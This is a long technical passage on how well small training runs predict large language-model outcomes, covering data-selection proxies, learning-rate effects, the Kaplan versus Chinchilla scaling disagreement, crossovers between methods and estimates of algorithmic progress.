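The largest public test of filters for language models excluded repetition from the comparison. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 240 trillion tokens of web text from which researchers could build training sets for models of several sizes. The smallest model has 412 million parameters and takes 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The standard 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.7 × 10^21, about 285 times as much.

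DataComp-LM (2024) trained models of four sizes on datasets made with ten different recipes and checked how well the smaller models' results predicted those at 7 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.838 for models with 412 million parameters, 0.956 for 1.4 billion and 0.982 for 2.8 billion. The paper describes this as a high rank correlation, but the figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line. One or two recipes that do far better or worse than the rest can produce a high value even if some of the others change order. The paper also doesn't measure how much results vary between runs, because of limited compute.

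The pool of raw text at each size holds about 57 times as many tokens as the run needs. DCLM-Baseline, the filtered dataset from this work, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the full collection. The same filters would therefore leave roughly enough text for one pass at every size, which explains why a strict filter could stay ahead here but not in the image–caption experiments. At 7 billion parameters, keeping the top 10 percent of documents gave a score of 41.0 on 22 tasks (0 means guessing and 100 is perfect), compared with 39.8 for the top 15 percent and 38.7 for the top 20.

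Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how small a proxy model can be. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets (six from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four produced by methods for selecting useful data) and measured each model's loss on six test sets. The losses of the 57-million-parameter models closely tracked those of the 760-million-parameter models, although the smaller models took 1/175 as much compute to train.

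Small proxy models predicted the effects of training data on large models less reliably for two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Their predictions for these tests became poor at 40 million parameters, where the proxies used 1/370 as much compute as the large models. On two other tests, proxies that answered no better than chance still predicted which data would help a larger model, because the comparison used loss rather than accuracy.

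Choosing individual documents was more demanding. Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to estimate how much each training example would help on a given test, and trained the 760-million-parameter model on the examples with the highest estimates. The benefit began to shrink once the large model used four times as much compute as the proxy, though the selected examples still worked much better than random ones. A compute ratio that works for ranking whole datasets may therefore be too large for choosing documents within them.

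Datasets as different as Wikipedia and general web text are probably easier to rank than several versions of the same web crawl. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and harder test in *DataDecide*, with 25 data recipes, many of them variants of one another. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each recipe with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. They ranked the recipes by the models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, then measured the share of recipe pairs that fell in the same order for a small model as for the 1-billion-parameter models, which would be 50 percent by guessing.

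Ranking the 25 recipes by the results of models with 150 million parameters put about 80 percent of the 300 pairs in the right order, with roughly 50 times less compute. In some of the 60 or so misordered pairs, the two recipes probably differed so little that the choice hardly mattered, since the accuracy of two identical 1-billion-parameter runs could differ by a couple of points.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of training each recipe at several small sizes, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating. None made better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single size with the same compute, although extrapolation can in principle predict a crossover that one size cannot reveal. The researchers often saw the curves of different recipes cross, but could not reliably separate true crossings from noise. The success of the simple ranking suggests that few of the crossings were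 large.

The results also varied with the test. Small models predicted the order of the datasets well on school science questions, but some commonsense tests required much larger ones. On two programming tests, small models almost never wrote a correct program, so their accuracy could not show which data was better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct program, the share of correct decisions rose to 80 percent. On two common mathematics tests, decisions stayed near chance even with this change.

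### The learning rate can reverse a ranking

*DataDecide* used the same hyperparameters for all models of a given size, whichever data they trained on, but a developer who has chosen a dataset will then tune the hyperparameters to suit it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore asked whether small models can identify the data that is best after this tuning. They trained more than 20,000 models on 23 data recipes and tuned the large models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each recipe.

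Wang and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the small and the tuned large models was below 0.75 at the learning rates researchers normally use for small models, 3 × 10^−4 to 10^−3. With learning rates below 10^−4, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model they tried. They recommend 10^−5 to 10^−6.

The ranking of two datasets could change even when model size stayed the same. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM-Baseline and on a version with more of its repetitive text removed, using two similar learning rates. The original dataset gave better results at the lower rate, and the version with less repetition gave better results at the higher one.

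They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on the test text is about

−η · A + ½ · η² · B

A measures how far a step that fits the training data also improves predictions on the test text. B measures the curvature of the loss in the direction of the step, which makes large steps overshoot. In an invented example, one dataset has A = 5 and B = 8, and another has A = 4 and B = 2. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, the first lowers the loss by 0.46 and the second by 0.39. At η = 1, the first lowers it by 1 and the second by 3. A low learning rate makes the B term negligible, so the ranking depends mainly on A.

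When Wang and colleagues used small models with standard learning rates to pick the top few recipes, even the best of those could give the large model a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available recipe would have. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, lowering the loss by 0.25, from 3.0 to 2.75, takes almost six times as much compute.

At very low learning rates, the small models learn little, and their loss mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. Ten of the 23 recipes were mixtures from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and the main measure was loss on held-out text from the same collection. This resemblance may therefore have affected the results more than it would in a developer's own tests. However, lower learning rates also improved the agreement on multiple-choice tests. In tests of network designs,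 by contrast, raising the learning rate helped.

These results are compatible with the good agreement in *DataComp-LM*, where the recipes differed a lot and all models of the same size used the same settings. They leave the problem of repetition open, because Wang and colleagues trained every model on a single pass through its data. A short run at a low learning rate cannot show that a filtered dataset would run out in a longer run.

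### Predicting reasoning ability from small models

Screening training data with small models is hardest for mathematics and other multi-step problems, because small models solve almost none of them and their scores can be misleading. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model fell as it trained on more text, while the accuracy of much larger models rose steadily on the same data.

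The rBridge method measures a small model's loss, token by token, on solutions written by a much stronger model, rather than having the small model solve the problems. It gives more weight to tokens about which the stronger model was confident, so that steps in the argument count for more than formatting. Written-out reasoning resembles the small model's training text more than a bare answer does, so the loss on it is a steadier signal.

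Koh and colleagues tested whether small proxy models could rank training data, using the 25 recipes from *DataDecide*. With their measure, proxies with 4 to 98 million parameters put up to 80.8 percent of the pairs of recipes in the same order as models with 1.2 billion parameters did. The other measures they tried needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to do as well. The experiment used only a science test and a commonsense test, and left out mathematics problems because models with 1.2 billion parameters are too weak to score stably on them.

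For mathematics and programming, they tested larger models, with 13 and 32 billion parameters. They used the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model to predict how much the larger models' scores would rise as training on one dataset went from 250 billion to 3,750 billion tokens, with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. Such predictions help in deciding when to stop a run, but they are a weaker test than ranking datasets, because more training improves both the small model and the large one. The only comparison between datasets at this scale used one additional dataset and models with 7 billion parameters. The evidence that small models can choose the best data for mathematical reasoning is therefore still limited.

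### Gains from better data and better models since 2019

Researchers have also compared the total effects of better data and better model designs. An experiment from September 2026 combined seven model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. Each recipe includes the network design, the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) and the learning-rate schedule. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was from OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered crawl of the web.

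The researchers trained models with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and scored them on the same ten multiple-choice tests that Magnusson and colleagues used. They chose the balance of parameters and tokens separately for each combination and compute budget. At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the 2019 data, and the 2025 model recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe.

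The experiment is careful for its size. The researchers ran at least three seeds for the main curves and adjusted the learning rate for each model recipe, but not for each text collection. Work by Wang and colleagues suggests that adjusting it for each collection could change the ranking of similar collections. The largest run also used only half the compute of the smallest size in *DataComp-LM*.

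They concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding one effect for the model and one for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But their figures are hard to reconcile with full independence. If the two gains multiplied, the total improvement would be about 44-fold, whereas the combined rate they report, 1.57 times per year, compounds to about 15-fold over six years. Some of the benefit of a better model recipe may overlap with the benefit of better data, or the scores may be noisier than they seem.

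The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText. It contains medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The researchers expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it is much bigger, but the experiment was too small to test this. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion, so it repeats no data. Repetition would begin at about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, just beyond the largest run.

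The researchers give several reasons why the balance between data and models could shift at larger scale. A small model can store only a little, so poor text hurts it more, while a large model may absorb the poor text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also forces large runs to repeat their data. Developers often train on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this uses up good text sooner. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, about half of DCLM-Baseline. At ten times that ratio, it would need more than five passes through the dataset.

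They also think that model improvements may matter more in large runs than their figure of 3.7 suggests. Many were designed to keep large runs stable, to handle long texts, or to fit within the chips' memory, and a run of 10^19 FLOP has few of these problems. The experiment also did not measure the benefit of changes that only make a finished model cheaper to run.

Sorscher and colleagues predicted the opposite, that the gains from good data selection should grow with the size of the original dataset because the developer can discard more of it. The two predictions make different assumptions about the supply of text. If the supply grows as fast as the training run, a strict filter can keep its advantage at any size. But most of the recent collections in the September 2026 experiment were selected from a single archive of web pages, Common Crawl, which grows much more slowly than training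 budgets. The gains from filtering alone will therefore probably shrink as training runs grow, although new sources or text written by models could extend the supply.

The idea that data quality matters less for larger models has less support. In tests by Li and colleagues, models trained on DCLM-Baseline outscored those trained on RefinedWeb, an older filtered dataset, by 6.0 points at 1.4 billion parameters (31.1 to 25.1) and by 7.2 points at 6.9 billion (44.1 to 36.9). The advantage did not shrink over that range, but training at either size did not require repeating much text.

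## Whether better small experiments would have given the right answer, 2020 to 2026

Retuning moved the crossover between neural and phrase-based translation more than thirtyfold, so some small experiments gave the wrong answer because of how researchers ran them. If that were the usual cause, laboratories could avoid most mistakes by running better small experiments. The best-studied test of this idea is how to divide training compute between parameters and data. Small runs produced bad advice on this question, and developers followed it for about two years.

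Kaplan and colleagues, whose models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, advised increasing parameters in proportion to compute to the power of 0.73 and data in proportion to compute to the power of 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and put both exponents at about 0.5. If two developers start from the same well-balanced model and each follows one of these rules, then after a 100,000-fold increase in compute, the developer following Kaplan's rule has a model 14 times larger than the other's, trained on a fourteenth as much data.

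Several companies built large models with few training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 0.5, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam, over 7 points more than Gopher, and costs much less to run because it is smaller.

### What went wrong in the small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule but did not show that a better schedule would change the advice. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. No run used more than about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. They first reproduced the old result by copying the original batch size and schedule, then corrected the suspected mistakes one after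 another. The table gives the exponent for parameters on two collections of web text.

| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| + compute of the output layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| + shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| + learning-rate decay fitted to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

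(The last row keeps the first two corrections. The 2020 study also had a raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues lowered to 0.73 with a correction for batch size.)

The first mistake was that Kaplan and colleagues left the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, out of their compute estimates. This made the estimates about 10 percent too low for the larger models in the experiment and about 90 percent too low for the smallest.

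The second mistake was using the same long warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, for every model. It lasted 3,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 1.57 billion tokens. A model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, so it would finish training before the warmup was a tenth complete. Small models did better with far more data than that because they needed it to get through the warmup. The best amount of data was therefore too high for small models and seemed to grow too slowly with compute.

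The large batch caused the third problem. At 524,288 tokens per step, 100 million tokens last for 191 steps, too few to train a network well. Smaller batches needed a different value of β2, the setting that controls how long the optimizer averages over past gradients. Without that change, small batches would have looked worse than they are.

Learning-rate decay, the first suspected cause, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Decay lowered the loss at every size, so Hoffmann and colleagues were right that it matters, but it hardly changed the best balance between parameters and data. The shorter warmup and the tuning, by contrast, lowered the loss a lot for small models and almost not at all for large ones.

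Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reproduced the 2020 result using the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. They used the formula to simulate 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and, like the 2020 study, left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of the model size. The simulated data gave an exponent close to 0.73.

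Two models from the 2020 study show how the choice of which parameters to count can have this effect. The smaller has 2 layers of width 128, with about 0.4 million parameters in the layers and 6.4 million in the embedding table. The larger has 48 layers of width 1,600, with 1.47 billion parameters in the layers and 80 million in the table. The larger model is 3,750 times the size of the smaller if only the layers are counted, but 228 times if the table is included. If data should grow in proportion to the total count, it will seem to grow much more slowly than the model when only the layers are counted.

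The simulation assumes that a formula fitted to models with at least 70 million parameters also holds for models with a few thousand, which nobody had checked. The experiments by Porian and colleagues are stronger evidence, and they show that small runs could have given the right advice. Their largest run used about 23,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. But they knew the accepted answer before they began, so they may have stopped looking for errors once their result matched it.

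### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The warmup, batch size and optimizer settings should all have changed with model size. Developers can tune small models at each size but can usually train the largest model only once, so they need a rule for choosing its settings in advance.

One such rule, based on a rough argument, is to divide the learning rate η by the layer's width D. Each output of the layer is a sum of D products of a weight and an input. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, changes each weight by about η at every step, however large the gradient is. If those changes all push the sum the same way, the output moves by about η · D · x, where x is the typical size of an input. The learning rate that suits a width of 512 therefore moves the output six times as far at a width of 3,072. Dividing η by D cancels this effect.

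Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, used this kind of reasoning to develop a method that scales the initial weights and the learning rates with width, so that the best settings for a small model remain the best for a much wider one. A developer can then tune the small model thoroughly and copy its settings to the wider one.

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) points out two limits of the method. The theory mainly covers width, but developers usually also increase depth, batch size and the number of training steps. The method helps tune a given design, but tuning is only a small part of choosing between designs, optimizers or datasets.

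### Crossovers caused by scaling rules

Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reports three crossovers in language models, where one method overtakes another as scale increases. In the first, he trained six-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 6,144 and compared a fixed learning rate of 2/1,024 with a rate of 2/D, where D is the width. The two did about equally well up to a width of 1,024, with the fixed rate perhaps slightly ahead. Above that width, the 2/D rate did better, and its lead grew as the models got wider.

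The fixed rate also made the loss spike during training at a width of 3,072. Rescaling the queries and keys in the attention layers stopped the spikes and lowered the loss, but the 2/D rule still did better than the fixed rate when both setups used the rescaling. A team that had stopped after adding the rescaling would have kept the fixed rate and wasted compute at every larger size.

In the second case, a setup based on the transfer method beat a simpler one in small models but lost to it in larger ones. The setup kept weight decay constant as the models grew, which the method's inventors recommend. According to Xiao, their theory assumes a fixed number of training steps, but his larger models trained for longer, at 20 tokens per parameter, and constant decay kept the weights too small over the long runs.

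The third crossover has no explanation. Xiao combined a gated activation function, wider feed-forward layers, stronger weight decay and a step that rescales the gradients before each update. The combination did better than the baseline in small models and was less sensitive to the learning rate, but it fell behind at around 2 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

He then checked whether extrapolation would have predicted the crossover. He fitted a power law plus a constant to five runs of each setup, none larger than 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The curves predicted a crossover at 4 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 18 times the compute at which it actually occurred. A laboratory that relied on these curves to plan a run of 10^21 FLOP would have chosen the wrong setup. OpenAI has shown accurate predictions for GPT-4 across a factor of 1,000 or more in compute, but it did not disclose the technique. Predicting the loss of one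 recipe is also easier than predicting which of two similar recipes will do better.

Xiao thinks crossovers are probably unavoidable. A rule for growing a transformer has to set its width, depth, data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay at every compute budget. Any rule people use is probably not the best, so another rule is likely to overtake it at some budget.

### Hundreds of settings for a tiny model

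Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), at Meta and New York University, are more optimistic in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that poor tuning, which hurts small models far more than large ones, led many researchers to conclude that scaling laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable.

Researchers trained transformers at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on up to 32 tokens per parameter. At each size they tried random combinations of seven settings, including batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and they tested more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes. They fitted scaling laws to the models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on the larger ones.

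With 4 combinations tried per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but imprecise. It predicted the larger models accurately only with 256 combinations.

Good settings are rarer in small models. Lourie and colleagues measured loss in bits per character, which allows comparison between models that split text differently. The share of combinations of settings within 0.1 bits of the best rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. With four random tries, a researcher has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one such combination at the smaller size and a 73 percent chance at the larger. Even this standard is loose, because if a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats of loss per token, which is larger than the advantage of many new methods.

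They explain the difference by the number of settings that effectively matter. Near the best combination, loss rises roughly as the square of the distance from it. To stay within a small excess loss ε, a combination can be off by about √ε in each direction that matters, so if γ directions matter, the share of combinations that qualify is about ε^(γ/2). The best of M random tries lands where that share is about 1/M, which gives

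ε ≈ M^(−2/γ)

Estimates of γ fell towards 1 as models grew. 100 tries with γ = 2 bring a model as close to its best loss as 14 tries with γ = 1 or 858 with γ = 3, according to a more exact version of the formula. The calculation ignores random differences between runs, which limit the gain from more tries.

Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable scaling law each time. They tested how well a formula fits the loss, while Porian and colleagues measured the best balance between parameters and data, so the two results do not contradict each other. Decaying the learning rate cut the prediction error by 98 percent, but a scaling law was recognisable without it.

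Extrapolating much further is harder. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss.

They also work out how a mistake at one size carries over to a prediction, for the simpler case of a straight line on logarithmic axes. With four evenly spaced sizes, numbered 1 to 4, the predicted log loss at size u is a weighted sum of the four measurements, and the measurement at size j has weight

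h_j = 1/4 + (u − 2.5)(j − 2.5)/5

For example, one could predict the loss at 2 billion parameters from the losses at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million. The target is six doublings beyond the largest of these sizes, so u is 10 and the weights on the four losses are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5. If the loss at 34 million is 1 percent too high, the prediction is 2.5 percent too high, while the same error at 4 million makes the prediction 2 percent too low. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent error in loss corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in compute.

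The negative weight matters because incomplete tuning can only make a loss too high, and it affects the smallest models most. A method that is hard to tune at small size will therefore seem to improve faster with scale than it does. This effect alone may explain some extrapolated crossovers.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where to put normalization layers in a transformer, which took the field nearly three years to settle. A normalization layer rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, and the original 2017 design normalized the sum, which is called post-norm. In 2018 Baevski and Auli normalized the layer's input instead, which is called pre-norm. A 2019 comparison favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. Xiong and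 colleagues largely settled the question in 2020 with a theoretical analysis of gradients at the start of training, and pre-norm became standard.

The new experiment used models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings for pre-norm at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried 511 combinations at the smallest size, 512 at the middle one and 128 at the largest. Before comparing the two designs, they checked whether each was well tuned, whether tuning got easier with size, whether models with equal loss scored equally on a few multiple-choice tests, and whether a law fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted the results at the largest.

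Pre-norm passed all the checks easily. Post-norm also passed, but good settings were rarer, many combinations still ended at a poor loss even in the larger models, and the fitted law was less accurate. Pre-norm had the lower loss across the tested range.

Whether pre-norm or post-norm wins beyond that range depends on whether the two designs are assumed to have the same irreducible loss. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate value for each design, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win. When they required both designs to share one value, the curves predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead and that its lead would grow with compute.

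A small difference in the constant term in a scaling law can change which design is better at large scale. In an invented example, one design has a loss of 2.0 + 2.0 · c^(−0.15) and another has a loss of 1.9 + 2.2 · c^(−0.14), where c is compute relative to the smallest run. The first design's loss is lower by 0.10 at c = 1 and by 0.05 at c = 100, but the second design's loss becomes lower at about c = 15,000. Experiments that cover only the first hundredfold increase in compute can hardly distinguish a constant of 1.9 from one of 2.0.

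Assuming a shared value is more natural here because the text is equally unpredictable for both designs, but it is less safe when one design has a built-in limit, as naive Bayes does. Post-norm's predicted win could also come from incomplete tuning of its small models, which would make its curve too steep. Lourie and colleagues say that post-norm's scaling law could benefit from more tuning.

The researchers recommend pre-norm because it was easier to tune, did better where they had data, and kept its lead under the shared assumption. The field had already reached the same conclusion. The study was a fair test of whether small runs could have found the answer sooner, but the researchers knew which answer to expect when they chose between two fits that disagreed.

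The experiment took little compute. When data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The comparison used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, and the 256 runs at the largest size, 134 million, account for 4 of those. Extra stretches of training with a decaying learning rate add to this total.

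The approach works only for comparing models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues judge designs by loss because they expect two models with equal loss to have equal abilities, and changing the data breaks that link. Even with the same data, the link may fail for some designs, as it did for one change to attention in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Testing small models would reveal a large failure of this kind on easy tests, but not a weakness on tasks that small models cannot do at all.

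### Checks that small runs cannot provide

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, doubt that careful small experiments can be enough. They borrow a distinction from the social sciences between internal validity, which means that an experiment measures a real effect of the change under test, and external validity, which means that the effect also holds in the setting people care about. A controlled comparison of small models usually has internal validity. König and colleagues argue that only larger runs, not more small ones, can establish external validity.

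Skeptics of small experiments accept that small runs often predict well. DeepSeek predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions fail more often when the training recipe changes along with the size, as when a different learning rate reverses a ranking of datasets. On this view, calling a trend a "scaling law" is already a claim about sizes that nobody has tested.

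The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lourie and colleagues tested their laws on models larger than those used to fit the laws, which is the kind of check König and colleagues ask for, though only up to 268 million parameters. The groups disagree about what happens beyond the largest models tested. Lourie and colleagues expect the final increase in size to be the easy part, because large models work well with a wide range of settings.

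Xiao's first two crossovers partly support the view that better small experiments would have given the right answer. Both came from a poor rule for choosing one setting, and tuning each model separately would probably have removed them. But nobody can tune the largest model separately. A developer who can train only once is better off with a design that has a reliable rule for its settings, even if a design without one would perform better after a full search.

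The unexplained third case supports König and colleagues. The curves fitted five runs per setup well but predicted the crossover at the wrong scale. Extending the series to runs ten times larger, at 4 × 10^20 FLOP, would have revealed the error, and each run would have used less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Intermediate runs like these are the obvious remedy when a laboratory has only a few ideas to test. Xiao estimates that properly evaluating one idea can take days or weeks, more than 100 graphics processors and a group of researchers, so a laboratory with hundreds of ideas still has to reject most of them after small tests.

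### The ideas nobody scaled up

The known methods that won only at scale are all ones that someone scaled up. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 although prompting had worked badly in GPT-2, and their results are on record. If another group dropped an equally good idea after a weak small test, no large run exists to show the mistake, so the record is subject to survivorship bias. Xiao warns that insufficient tuning can make researchers reject good ideas and that a weak baseline can make them accept bad ones, but only the second kind of error comes to light when a laboratory does the large run.

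In a hypothetical laboratory with 200 ideas, 10 would beat the current method at full scale. Small-scale screening passes 40 percent of those 10 and 10 percent of the other 190, so 4 good ideas and 19 others go on to large runs, and the other 6 good ideas are missed. Of the 23 large runs, 4 succeed, or 17 percent, which is more than three times the 5 percent success rate of choosing ideas at random.

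The small tests missed 6 of the 10 winners, which remain among the 177 rejected ideas. Anyone who later looks at the 4 known successes will find that all of them did well in small tests, and may wrongly conclude that small tests never miss a winner.

The laboratory could lower its standard or improve its tests.

| Screening | Winners passed | Others passed | Large runs | Share that pay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
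| As above | 4 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 23 | 17% |
| Lower standard | 7 of 10 | 57 of 190 | 64 | 11% |
| Better tests | 7 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 26 | 27% |

Lowering the standard finds three more winners but requires 41 more large runs, while better tests find the same three with only three more large runs. The compute for better tests is modest by the standards of large developers. Trying 256 combinations of settings for each of the 200 ideas, at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, would take about as much compute as 66 runs with a billion parameters each. That is under 3 percent of the compute used to train Chinchilla, although it involves more than 200,000 separate runs.

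Even a perfectly tuned test at 34 million parameters would not detect a benefit that first appears at a billion parameters, or only on problems that small models never solve.

The laboratory could only find out how many winners it misses by scaling up some of the ideas it had rejected. If it picked 20 of the 177 at random, it would have about a 50% chance of finding any missed winner, and the check would cost nearly as much as the 23 runs it had already done. Few laboratories have a reason to spend that much on ideas they expect to fail. A missed winner is more likely to be found years later, when someone else tries the idea again, as happened when researchers rebuilt the LSTM to train in parallel and found that it could rival transformers of similar size.

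## Measuring and restricting research whose value depends on scale, 2024 to 2026

Forecasters often measure progress in AI methods by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this requirement halves about every eight months for language models. At that pace, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain exists only in large training runs. If so, developers with little compute have seen much slower progress, and laws that limit the size of training runs may also limit algorithmic progress.

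### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues did not train old and new methods side by side. They analysed the published results of hundreds of language models and fitted a scaling law in which performance depends on the date as well as on compute. In simplified form:

effective compute = C · 2^(t/T)

Here C is training compute, t is the number of months since the start of the period, and T is the doubling time. If a model uses an eighth of the compute to match one from two years earlier, that counts as three doublings in 24 months, so T is 8 months.

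Their estimate of the doubling time T was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The total gain is very sensitive to T. Gundlach and colleagues quote a total gain of 22,000 with T rounded to 8 months, which implies 14.4 doublings in 9.6 years. Over the same period, a T of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 270, and a T of 4.5 months gives about 50 million.

The statistical model also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any date, and that methods improved only with time. But the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a single method whose advantage grows with compute looks like a steady stream of new inventions in the data.

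### Rebuilding the gain from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the factor of 22,000 piece by piece. They first trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one feature at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalizing before each layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimizer reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and the SwiGLU activation function by 1.17.

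These factors do not simply multiply. When the researchers reverted four features at once, the product of the separate gains predicted a factor of 3.55, but the fitted lines gave 1.33. The individual training curves gave 2.7, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks. The researchers suspect that an old part does more harm in a modern design than in its original one. If so, combining published improvements would overstate progress.

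Most of their total comes from two changes that depend on scale. The table shows their breakdown at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later transformer features and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
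| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares compare their logarithms. The LSTM and rebalancing rows together make up 88 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from rebalancing without training models to measure it. They assumed that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and worked out how much compute a developer wastes by dividing it between parameters and data as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. By that formula, the Chinchilla rule gives a gain by a factor of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost 1 at 10^19, 1.8 at 10^21 and 7 at 10^23. A comparison at 10^19 FLOP would therefore have found almost no difference between the two rules. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, which is unknown for many models.

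The total gain is far lower at small compute. At about 10^15 FLOP, multiplying the transformer's 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM by published estimates for mixture of experts (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives 76, less than a hundredth of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain could be only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. They compare this with Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, which gives a factor of 32 over ten years.

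The total of 76 includes data and tokenizers, but the total of 3,360 does not. Without them, the small-scale total is about 16, so the contrast between scales is sharper than it first appears. Including them in the larger total instead gives about 16,000, which would explain most of the remaining gap to 22,000. However, the estimates for data and tokenizers are rough, and better data alone gave a gain of 12 in the September 2026 experiment on data and model recipes.

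### Why the rate depends on the reference method

If a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. The model's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Its gain over an ordinary dense transformer stays at the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assign to mixture of experts, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

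Both answers are correct. The LSTM comparison measures how much compute someone would need today if transformers did not exist, which is a reasonable historical question. It does not show that next year's model will be more efficient than this year's at the same compute.

A forecaster can also count the same gain twice. If the LSTM is the reference, effective compute is the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's loss, and loss falls with it at the LSTM's slower rate. Putting that figure into the transformer's steeper scaling law counts the benefit of its better exponent a second time.

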